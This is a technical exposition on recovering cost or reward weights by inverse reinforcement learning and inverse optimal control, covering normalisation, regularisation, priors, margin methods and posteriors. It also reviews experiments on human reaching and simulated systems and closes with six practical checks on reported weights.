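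All three rows predict the same choices. In the bottom row, the person seems to receive a large reward for moving into A and an equal penalty for leaving. The reward is 13.86, ten times 1.39, because a one-off reward has to replace an hourly benefit that continues indefinitely, and $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

None of these rows gives the true reward of the person who earns 1.54 for every hour spent in A, whatever they choose next. That person earns 1.54 for choosing B while in A, so an anchor of zero for choosing B is false. An analyst who knew to set the anchor to 1.54 in room A and zero in room B would recover this person's true reward with the same calculation. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that, in general, exactly one bounded reward explains the choices and satisfies the anchor condition,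 and that it is the agent's own reward if the agent's reward satisfies the condition.

The calculation for larger problems has two steps. First, the analyst estimates the choice probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, which is an ordinary classification problem. Then a regression method finds $Q(s,a)$, the discounted value of an agent that receives $\ln\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$ at each step and acts according to $\mu$ after the current action. The normalised reward is

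$$r(s,a)=g(s)+Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a').$$

These steps return a reward even if the agent doesn't choose as the noise model assumes, because for any set of positive choice probabilities there is a reward that explains them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* warns that the recovered reward may then differ from the one that drives the agent. Obtaining a reward is therefore not evidence for the behavioural model or the anchor.

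Evidence for an anchor can come from outside the choice data. For example, if a hospital has records of outcomes under standard care, an analyst can set the average reward under standard care to match them. A "do nothing" action is a natural anchor if doing nothing has a known value. But methods that rely on data about the anchor action work poorly if the agent seldom takes it.

Some questions have the same answer under every normalisation rule. Suppose an analyst compares always choosing A with always choosing B, starting in room A. Under the top row of the table, always choosing A earns 1.39 an hour, for a discounted total of 13.86, and always choosing B earns nothing. Under the bottom row, always choosing A earns nothing, and always choosing B loses 13.86 on the first move. The difference is 13.86 either way. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that such differences are always the same under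 every rule if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Predictions of how the agent would choose after losing some of its options don't depend on the normalisation either.

With a discount factor of 0.5, however, the difference is 2.77 under the top row and 13.86 under the bottom row. An analyst needs a reason to believe the normalisation is correct in order to predict behaviour under a new discount factor or new transition probabilities, or to interpret individual rewards.

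### Ridge penalties

The most common penalty, called *ridge*, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. It can't replace normalisation when the equations have zero on the right-hand side, because zero weights then minimise both the error and the penalty. The right-hand side isn't zero in the example with nearly parallel features, because the effort weight is fixed at 1. A measurement error of 0.2 in that example changed the estimate from $(1,1)$ to $(-19,21)$. The table shows the ridge estimates for the data with that error and for exact data from an agent with true weights $(2,0)$.

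| $\lambda$ | True weights $(1,1)$, noisy data | True weights $(2,0)$, exact data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(-19,\,21)$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| 0.0001 | $(-5.67,\,7.67)$ | $(1.33,\,0.67)$ |
| 0.01 | $(0.90,\,1.10)$ | $(1.00,\,0.99)$ |
| 1 | $(0.67,\,0.67)$ | $(0.67,\,0.67)$ |

At $\lambda=0.01$, the estimates in the middle and right-hand columns are nearly the same, although the right-hand agent doesn't penalise the second feature at all. The penalty splits the weight roughly equally in both cases, since $1^2+1^2$ is smaller than $2^2+0^2$. The middle estimate is close to the truth only because that agent's true weights are also roughly equal.

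This happens because ridge multiplies the component of the unpenalised estimate along each singular direction by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is the singular value. Ridge keeps 99.5% of the component along the direction in which both weights rise together, where $\sigma^2$ is about 2, but only 0.5% along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, where $\sigma^2$ is about 0.00005. It therefore removes nearly all the noise in the difference between the weights and nearly all the information about that difference.

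The penalty also suppresses the large variation between recordings that would otherwise warn an analyst that the individual weights are unreliable. With measurement errors of standard deviation 0.1, setting $\lambda=0.01$ reduces the standard deviation of each weight between recordings from about 10 to about 0.07. For the agent with weights $(2,0)$, repeated fits would therefore cluster tightly around $(1.00,0.99)$, and an analyst who took the small spread as a measure of accuracy would wrongly trust these values. The ridge fit still recovers the sum of the weights here, apart from a slight shrinkage, but not how that sum is divided between them.

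*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) recommends choosing the strength of a penalty, here $\lambda$, by how well the model predicts decisions outside the training data, for example by cross-validation. This is sensible if prediction is the goal, but it doesn't show how to split the weight correctly between the two features if they are nearly parallel in the new data as well.

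A penalty can also pull the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a prior guess of $(2,0)$, the noisy measurement that gave $(-19,21)$ gives $(1.90,0.10)$, whereas pulling towards zero gave $(0.90,1.10)$. This is useful if the guess rests on independent evidence, such as a separate experiment. Otherwise, the reported split between the weights mostly repeats the guess.

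Some regularisation terms don't penalise the weights. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations*, a small term $\lambda I$ only keeps the inverse of a covariance matrix numerically stable. It affects how the method combines noisy measurements but doesn't pull the weights towards zero.

### Priors on consistent choices

A traveller who picks route A 100 times out of 100 has no finite maximum-likelihood weight. A normal prior centred on zero gives a finite answer, because very large weights become improbable. With $\beta=1$ and prior variance $s^2$, the most probable weight after 100 choices of A satisfies

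$$\frac{100}{1+e^{w}}=\frac{w}{s^2}.$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the data favour larger weights, and the right-hand side measures how strongly the prior shrinks them towards zero. The table also gives the results for travellers who sometimes pick B.

| Choices of A | No prior | $s^2=1$ | $s^2=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.19 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
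| 100 of 100 | no finite value | 3.36 | 7.23 |

The prior makes little difference with 90 choices of A but determines the estimated weight with 100. Making the prior vaguer doesn't lead to a stable value, since a variance of 10,000 would give 11.38. An analyst who reports 3.36 or 7.23 should therefore also report the prior. The data establish the weight's sign and that it is not small, but they don't determine its exact size.

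### Penalties depend on units

A weight of 0.1 per minute describes the same cost as a weight of 6 per hour, but a squared penalty on the weight is $0.1^2=0.01$ in the first case and $6^2=36$ in the second.

Suppose a commuter chooses between two routes 100 times and always picks the one that is 30 minutes faster, and the analyst uses a prior variance of 1 for the weight on time. If time is measured in minutes, the most probable weight is 0.31 per minute, or 18.4 per hour. If time is measured in hours, the most probable weight is 4.6 per hour. The change of unit alone makes one estimate four times the other. In a model with several features, changing the units of one feature can therefore also change the estimated ratios between weights.

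The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the data before adding the penalty. The result no longer depends on units, but it depends on which options the data contain. For example, if travel times vary by five minutes in one city and by an hour in another, the same penalty restricts the weight per minute much more in the second city. Comparing penalised weights across studies therefore requires the same feature scaling and the same $\lambda$.

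### Sparse weights and simple rewards

The goal of a *sparse* fit is to set as many weights as possible to exactly zero. The usual method penalises the sum of the absolute weights, known as the $\ell_1$ norm. With a penalty of 0.01 times this sum, the noisy measurement that gave $(-19,21)$ gives about $(0,2)$, and the equally likely measurement that gave $(21,-19)$ gives about $(2,0)$. The true weights are $(1,1)$ in both cases. As with non-negative fits, noise determines which feature keeps a non-zero weight, so a zero weight doesn't mean that the agent is indifferent to that feature.

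An $\ell_1$ penalty has no effect if the weights are non-negative and normalised to sum to 1, because their $\ell_1$ norm is then always 1.

Rouot and Lasserre discuss an earlier method that searches over polynomial costs of high degree with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Raising the penalty gives a cost with fewer terms but a worse fit. Rouot and Lasserre instead search only polynomials of low degree and fix the trace. This recovered the true cost exactly in all four of their test problems, without a penalty. The restriction acts like a strong prior, so the result depends on whether the allowed polynomials include the true cost. If the misfit stays high even after the solver has searched thoroughly, they suggest that the allowed set is probably too small.

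Sparsity can also apply to changes over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study noisy agents whose rewards may change from step to step before a deadline. They look for a reward that explains the behaviour and changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It extends each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the choices in it, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in reasonable computing time.

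In the two-room example, suppose the person now makes three choices, picking A 80% of the time in the first two and 50% in the last. A steady reward of 1.54 for each hour in A would explain this, since the last choice no longer affects any reward. So would a reward of 1.39 for choosing A that disappears before the last choice. The method picks the steady reward because it doesn't change over time. That is the right answer if the person's preferences are stable, but the choices fit both explanations equally well.

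Shehab and colleagues also consider a *rank* prior, which selects the smallest number of features that can express the rewards at all times. The method has to find both the features $U$ and their weights $\alpha_t$, and the reward at time $t$ is their product $U\alpha_t$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the features $UM$ and the weights $M^{-1}\alpha_t$ give the same reward. With one feature, doubling the feature and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. If the prior is right, an analyst can therefore interpret the number of features and the resulting rewards, but not the individual weights.

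### Margins and the middle of the cone

Perfectly consistent choices often leave a cone of possible weights. Suppose a commuter pays one euro to save ten minutes but refuses to pay three. If $a$ is the weight on ten minutes and $b$ the weight on a euro, then $b\le a\le3b$, so an hour is worth between 6 and 18 euros. Both choices fit every value in that range equally well.

*Maximum-margin* methods find the smallest weights under which each observed decision beats every alternative by at least a set amount. If that amount is 1, the commuter's weights must satisfy $a-b\ge1$ and $3b-a\ge1$. The smallest weights that do are $(2,1)$, and with these weights an hour is worth 12 euros.

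Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose a related choice, the *incenter*. This is the direction inside the cone with the largest angle to the nearest boundary. Since each boundary comes from an observed decision, the incenter is the cost vector that tolerates the largest change in the data before it stops explaining one of the decisions. To find it, they require a larger advantage over alternatives whose features differ more. If an observed decision $\hat x$ has features $\phi(\hat x)$ and an alternative $x$ has features $\phi(x)$, the problem is

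$$\min_w\ \|w\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\left(\phi(x)-\phi(\hat x)\right)\ge\|\phi(x)-\phi(\hat x)\|$$

for every observed decision and every alternative. The commuter's two constraints become $a-b\ge\sqrt2$ and $3b-a\ge\sqrt{10}$, and the smallest solution is $(3.70,2.29)$. An hour is then worth 9.71 euros.

Angles change with units, so the incenter does too. If time is measured in single minutes instead of blocks of ten, the incenter gives a value of 11.89 euros per hour. All these figures lie between 6 and 18 euros, and the data support each of them equally. The length of the vector $(3.70,2.29)$ has no meaning either, because doubling the required advantage would double both weights.

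Another option is the *circumcenter*, which minimises the largest angle to any cost vector in the cone. It protects against the worst possible true cost, whereas the incenter protects against errors in the data. The two coincide when there are two weights but can be far apart when there are three or more. For a narrow cone whose cross-section is a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the circumcenter lies at the midpoint of the longest side, so a tiny change in the data could make it inconsistent with an observed decision. The incenter lies a distance of 1 from every side. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also prove that finding the worst angle for the circumcenter is NP-hard in general, while the incenter solves a convex problem if the cone has an interior.

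When no weights explain every decision, the method allows violations of the constraints and adds them to the penalty. The required advantage (the margin) then also stops zero weights from counting as a perfect fit, because they give the observed decisions no advantage, so every decision adds to the loss. Barron and Zhang use a similar loss to tune a robot's weights from corrections such as "go faster here". They set the margin to 0.001, require non-negative weights and fix their sum.

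A margin or incenter estimate is a reasonable way to choose one cost for a controller, but an analyst who wants to describe the agent should report the range of weights consistent with the agent's decisions. For a cone with flat sides, such as the commuter's, a computer can find the smallest and largest ratio of each weight to a positive reference weight. Shehab and colleagues note that recent research increasingly aims to learn the whole set of rewards that explain the behaviour, but that there is no general agreement on how to pick one from it.

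### Posteriors

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior with the data and returns a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the weights. Its centre can equal a penalised estimate, but its spread shows which combinations of weights the data leave uncertain.

For the nearly parallel features, ridge with $\lambda=0.01$ is equivalent to assuming measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent normal priors on the two weights with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior for the noisy measurement is centred on the ridge estimate, $(0.90,1.10)$:

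| Quantity | Posterior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Second weight | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Sum | 1.99 | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The data reduced the uncertainty about the sum by a factor of 14 but barely changed the uncertainty about the difference. The two weights have a correlation of −0.99, so if one is larger than estimated, the other is almost certainly smaller. For an agent with true weights $(2,0)$, the posterior would be centred on $(1.00,0.99)$ with the same standard deviations. The true values are quite plausible under this posterior, whereas the spread of 0.07 between repeated ridge fits would seem to rule them out.

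If a weight's posterior is nearly as wide as its prior, the data did little to constrain it, however reasonable the estimate looks. This comparison should include sums, differences and ratios of weights, because separate error bars for individual weights wouldn't show that their sum is well determined.

A posterior still depends on its prior where the data don't constrain the weights. For the traveller who picks A 100 times out of 100, a prior variance of 1 gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4.5. A variance of 100 gives about 4.6 to 24, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. Both posteriors make weights near zero very unlikely, but the prior determines the upper end of each interval.

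Even a flat prior requires choosing which quantity it is flat over. If every value of the commuter's time between 6 and 18 euros an hour is equally likely, the mean is 12 euros an hour. If the prior is instead flat over hours per euro, across the corresponding range, the mean is 9.89 euros an hour. Repeating the analysis with several defensible priors shows which conclusions depend on the prior. For the commuter, changing the prior moves the estimate within the range of 6 to 18 euros but leaves the range unchanged.

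## What experiments show about trusting recovered weights

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the agent's true weights and can compare them with the recovered ones. The true weights aren't available for recordings of people, so researchers usually judge a fit by how closely the predicted movement follows the recorded one. Simulations that measure the errors in both the weights and the movement show that a close match to the movement is weak evidence that the recovered weights are correct.

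### Close trajectories from inaccurate weights

In 2013, Johnson and colleagues compared their residual method with the bilevel method and two margin methods, one by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng and one by Nathan Ratliff and colleagues. The conditions should make recovery easy, because each method received one noise-free recording of an optimal movement and the correct list of features. They ran 50 trials on each of three systems: an LQR, a unicycle that moves at constant speed and only steers, and an elastic rod that robot grippers hold at both ends.

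The table gives the average errors for two of the systems. The trajectory error is a sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed movements.

| Method | LQR, trajectory | LQR, weights | Rod, trajectory | Rod, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | $1.0\times10^{-16}$ | $6.4\times10^{-8}$ | $6.1\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| Bilevel | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.070 | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.034 |
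| Abbeel and Ng | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.171 | $8.0\times10^{-3}$ | 0.892 |
| Ratliff and colleagues | 0.026 | 0.699 | $8.8\times10^{-3}$ | 0.971 |

On the LQR, the bilevel method reproduced the movement almost perfectly, but its weights were off by 0.07 when the true weights lay between 0 and 1. The trajectory error looks so much smaller than the weight error partly because it is squared. For the cart with weights $(4,1)$, changing the position weight to 4.07 produces a total squared difference in position of only about 0.00001. A weight error ten times as large would increase that total roughly a hundredfold. A search that stops once the trajectory error is tiny can therefore stop while the weights are still visibly wrong.

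The rod's true cost is physical, because the rod settles into a shape that minimises its elastic energy and the weights are its stiffness constants. Abbeel and Ng's method predicted the shape with an error of 0.008 but recovered the weights with an error of 0.892. The method stops when its feature totals are close to the observed ones, so it isn't designed to recover accurate weights. Johnson and colleagues don't specify a common scaling for the four sets of weights, so a difference in overall scale could account for part of a large error. Either way, using the recovered weights as stiffnesses would misdescribe the material, even though the method predicted the rod's shape well.

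The rod results also show that trajectory error can be a poor way to rank methods. The bilevel method's trajectory error was about three times the residual method's, but its weight error was about 850 times as large. One likely reason is the forward solver. In a related test on the rod, the solver stopped before reaching the observed shape, which set a minimum trajectory error for every method.

In that related test, Johnson and colleagues added to the true cost sine and cosine terms that the listed features could not express. All four methods still found weights that approximately reproduced the movement, so a good fit was possible even with an incomplete feature list. On the LQR and unicycle problems, the residual method kept improving as the extra terms shrank, while the others levelled off. When the extra terms were large, it did about as well as the others.

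Theoretical work on models of human walking supports the same conclusion. *On the inverse optimal control problems of the human locomotion* proves that small changes in the cost lead to small changes in the optimal path, so slightly wrong weights still predict nearly the right path. But the proof doesn't rule out very different costs producing nearly equal paths.

### What noise does to the recovered weights

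The residual method was the most accurate of the four on perfect data, but it is fragile on noisy data. Suppose a camera system records a joint angle every 0.01 seconds with independent errors of 0.1°. Computing the acceleration from three successive readings gives an error with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt6\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx2{,}450\ \text{degrees per second squared}.$$

A smooth 90° movement that lasts 1.2 seconds has a peak acceleration of only about 360°/s². The optimality conditions contain mostly noise unless the analyst smooths the recording first.

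In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet compare recovered weights with known ones in simulation. They examine the singular values of the optimality conditions at several noise levels and for several models of movement. According to Bečanović and colleagues, Colombel's team found large errors in both the weights and the trajectories at a noise level of 0.1°. Real recordings can be much noisier. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) mention errors of several degrees in hip angles during walking.

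The single-level method of Bečanović and colleagues, which searches for the weights and a predicted trajectory together, tolerated far more noise. They tested it on their two-joint reaching task, with movements of 1.2 seconds and 120 samples. The five features were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They added noise to each joint at 11 levels between 0.1° and 10°, giving 121 combinations, and recovered the weights from a single noisy recording for each combination.

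The trajectory error grew in proportion to the noise, and only a few combinations produced a large error in the weights. In some of those, the weights were wrong even though the trajectory matched well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. With such features, wrong weights can fit the noisy data slightly better than the true weights.

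Each run also began from a random guess of the weights, so an isolated failure could be due to either noise or an unlucky start. Repeating the run from several starts on the same recording would separate the two causes. The published error maps cover only the single-level method, and the comparison with the bilevel method is about computing time, so the results don't show which method recovers weights more accurately from noisy data.

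Another approach is to model the noise itself. In human movement, the noise grows with the strength of the control signal. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf build this into the estimator in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*. According to the project summary published by HKHLR, a German network for high-performance computing, the method recovered the underlying cost from noisy trajectories in all of its tests, which covered simulated reaching, eye movements and randomly generated control problems. These simulations contained the same kind of noise the method assumes, so they show that recovery is possible when the noise model is right.

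Walking is a harder test because it involves more joints. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021), by Rebula and colleagues, simulates a walker with five rigid links moving in a vertical plane. The walker optimises a known cost function, so the experimenters can check the recovered one against it before anyone applies the method to people.

### When no weights fit

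All these methods return weights even if no combination of the features can explain the data. Bečanović and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this problem is by computing the distance from the observed movement to the nearest movement that is optimal under some choice of non-negative weights summing to 1. If that distance is large, the analyst should change the features.

A small example shows why the residual method can go badly wrong here. Someone places a lamp on a table, and the analyst assumes a mixture of two costs:

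$$(1-\alpha)\left(x^2+y^2\right)+\alpha\left((x-4)^2+10y^2\right).$$

The first is lowest at a socket at $(0,0)$, the second at a chair at $(4,0)$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best position is $(4\alpha,0)$, on the line between them. The lamp stands at $(3,1)$, so every predicted position is at least 1 unit away from it. The closest is $(3,0)$, with $\alpha=0.75$.

The residual method instead minimises the squared gradient at the observed position, which is

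$$(6-8\alpha)^2+(2+18\alpha)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $\alpha=0.03$, which predicts a lamp at $(0.12,0)$, about 3 units from the real one. The chair's cost is steep in the $y$ direction, so giving it any weight increases the violation there. The result suggests that the person cares almost only about the socket, although the lamp stands near the chair.

Bečanović and colleagues found the same effect with five quadratic features and 100 noisy data points in a plane. An exhaustive search and a bilevel search both put the average distance to the nearest explainable point at 4.09. The residual method chose points that were 6.98 away on average.

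Exhaustive search isn't practical for real movements, and a bilevel search can stop at a poor local solution. The method therefore also solves an easier convex problem whose answer can't exceed the true distance. In the example, this lower bound averaged 3.78, so an analyst who can accept an error of at most 2 can reject the features without trying every set of weights. The method currently requires convex quadratic features and linear constraints, and the published examples have only two or three variables.

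### Human reaching with weights that change over time

Two recent studies of human reaching use recordings that Bastien Berret and colleagues published in 2011. Seated participants pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, moving only the shoulder and elbow. Both studies use seven features: hand velocity, mechanical energy, a measure based on kinetic energy, joint acceleration, rate of change of torque, joint velocity and joint torque. They divide each movement into sections and give every section its own seven weights, so the model can represent, for example, people caring more about smoothness near the end.

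Both estimate the weights with a probabilistic method called Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MO-IRL). It compares each recorded movement with movements generated from the current weights, then adjusts the weights. It accepts a change only if solving the forward problem again gives a movement closer to the recording.

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues fitted weights to one person's movements, using ten trials for each posture. They tested the weights on that person's other ten trials and on 20 trials by a second person. The table gives the average error in the joint angles.

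| Sections | Weights per posture | Training trials | Same person, new trials | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Letting the weights change reduced the error for the second person by about 30%, so the improvement isn't just overfitting. Going from six sections to eight reduced the error on the training trials but not for the second person. In one posture, using 56 weights instead of seven constant ones barely reduced the error for the second person, from 4.6° to 4.3°.

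The study used the second person's movements only as a test, so it doesn't compare two people's weights. Two people could have different weights that predict similar movements, as happened with the simulated arm.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to 15 people and used half as many sections as time samples. They fitted the weights at three levels:

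- one set for each person and posture, from three trials
- one set for each person, from five trials, one per posture
- one shared set for everyone, from 75 trials.

The baseline was the constant weights that Berret and colleagues had found with a bilevel method. Averaged equally over the five postures, the error was 15.7° for those weights, 9.7° for the most specific fits and 12.5° for both the personal and the shared sets. The shared set reduced the error by about 20%. The paper reports 27.65%, but this is based on an overall error of 11.17°, which doesn't match the results for the individual postures. The paper also gives 11.17° as the overall error of the personal fits and as the posture 5 error of the most specific fits, so it is probably a copying mistake.

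The improvement was also uneven. From posture 2, the shared weights predicted the shoulder angle with an error of 13.1°, compared with 10.1° for the constant weights. The constant weights also came from a different estimator, which may account for some of the improvement. The 2025 study is better evidence for the effect of letting the weights change, because it used the same method with one section and with several.

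The personal weights predicted no better than the shared ones. This is consistent with people sharing a strategy, which is how Mehrdad and colleagues interpret it. Joint acceleration dominates the average weights for every posture, especially at the start and end of the movement. But averages can look alike even when individuals differ, and the 2026 study does not report how much the weights varied between people. It also tested the shared weights only on people and postures that had contributed to the fit, although most of the trials were new.

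### What the extra weights do to identifiability

Each extra weight adds an unknown without adding an equation. The arm has two joint torques, so once the costates are eliminated, the optimality conditions give two equations at each time step, or 200 for a movement with 100 steps. The unknowns are the weights and one multiplier for the required final position of the hand.

| Sections | Unknown weights | Equations from one movement |
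|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 200 |
| 6 | 42 | 200 |
| 8 | 56 | 200 |
| 50 | 350 | 200 |

The 2026 design uses 50 sections, which leaves the weights free to vary in at least 151 independent directions, including their common scale, even with perfect data. Requiring positive weights limits how far they can move in these directions but doesn't generally fix them. Repeating the same movement doesn't help, so the fits for one person and one posture can't determine the weights, even though those fits predict best.

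Fitting five postures together gives up to 1,000 equations for the same 350 weights, so the personal and shared fits could in principle determine their weights. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee this, because some features may be nearly parallel. Three of the seven features are based on squared velocities, one for the hand, one for the joints, and one for the joints weighted by the arm's mass.

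The cart shows what the ambiguity looks like. Suppose its weights can change over time, with $w_1(t)=ae^{ct}$ on squared position and $w_2(t)=e^{ct}$ on squared control. The observed path $e^{-2t}$ is optimal whenever

$$a=4-2c .$$

If the weights are constant ($c=0$), the position weight is 4 times the effort weight. The ratio is 2 if both weights grow with $c=1$, and 6 if both shrink with $c=-1$. All three sets of weights explain the path exactly, so an analyst who sees weights rise during a movement can't assume that the person's priorities changed.

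Weights that change over time can also hide a missing feature. When the cart's features put its target in the wrong place, the drift in the recovered position weight revealed the mistake. A model with a separate weight for each moment would fit that drift without error. The rise in the acceleration weight at the start and end of a reach could likewise reflect a real concern for smoothness or something the arm model lacks.

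Fitting velocities as well as joint angles can improve the estimated weights when the data are noisy, because it changes how much each error counts in the fit. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that it probably makes the weights more identifiable, but with perfect data it can't, because the velocities follow from the angles and add no new equations.

Neither study normalises the weights during the fit, and the 2025 study rescales them only for its plots. The test for accepting a step compares only movements, so it can't determine the weights' common scale. Both studies add a very small ridge penalty on each change in the weights rather than on the weights themselves. If changing a combination of weights wouldn't improve the fit, the penalty favours leaving it at its starting value. In the 2025 study, every weight started at 0.05.

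Mechanical energy was important in Berret and colleagues' 2011 analysis but had little influence in the two newer studies. Mehrdad and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the earlier normalisation, which fixes one weight as a reference, may explain the difference. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2011 fit was bilevel, and the ratios from such a fit don't depend on the reference weight unless it is zero. The explanation in the 2026 study is more convincing. With errors as large as 15°, many combinations of weights fit about equally badly, so the data may never have established the role of energy.

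### Checks on a reported set of weights

The experiments suggest six checks, which an analyst can usually make with the data and software already at hand.

1. Solve the forward problem with the recovered weights. Bečanović and colleagues observe that studies using residual methods rarely do this for human data. The analyst should start the solver from several guesses and report the error in physical units, such as degrees. A large error is a reason to reject the weights, but as the rod showed, a small one is not enough to accept them.

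2. Find out whether any weights could fit well. A bilevel search gives an error that is achievable, and the lower bound of Bečanović and colleagues, where it applies, gives one that no weights can beat. If even the lower bound is too high, the features need to change, and the current weights are not worth interpreting.

3. Report the singular values and the cost contributions. Small singular values, after rescaling the features, would reveal pairs such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Contributions show whether a large weight matters along the movement. For example, in a smooth one-second rotation of one joint by 1 radian, squared acceleration accumulates to 17.1 and squared velocity to 1.43. With equal weights, acceleration therefore contributes 12 times as much to the cost. The 2026 reaching study plots contributions next to the weights, which makes its claim about acceleration easier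 to assess.

4. Refit with another normalisation, keeping the data and the estimator the same. This would test directly whether normalisation explains the disagreement about energy. If the ratios change, the analyst should report the range, and look for noise in a residual fit or a reference weight close to zero.

5. Resample the data and refit. In the 2026 study, each of the most specific fits used three of the 20 available trials, so fits to other sets of three would show how much the weights vary. Resampling people would do the same for the shared weights. The analyst should also vary the starting weights while keeping the data fixed, because an algorithm that always begins at 0.05 can return stable values for weights that the data don't determine.

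6. Predict behaviour in a changed task. The three explanations of the cart's path agree as long as it has unlimited time. If the task instead ends after one second, with no penalty on the final position, a cart that starts at 1 should finish at 0.37 if its weights grow, 0.27 if they are constant and 0.22 if they shrink. For reaching, an analyst could fit four postures and predict the fifth, or move the bar. The new task should be one in which the competing sets of weights predict clearly different movements, which the analyst can find out by simulation before recording anyone.
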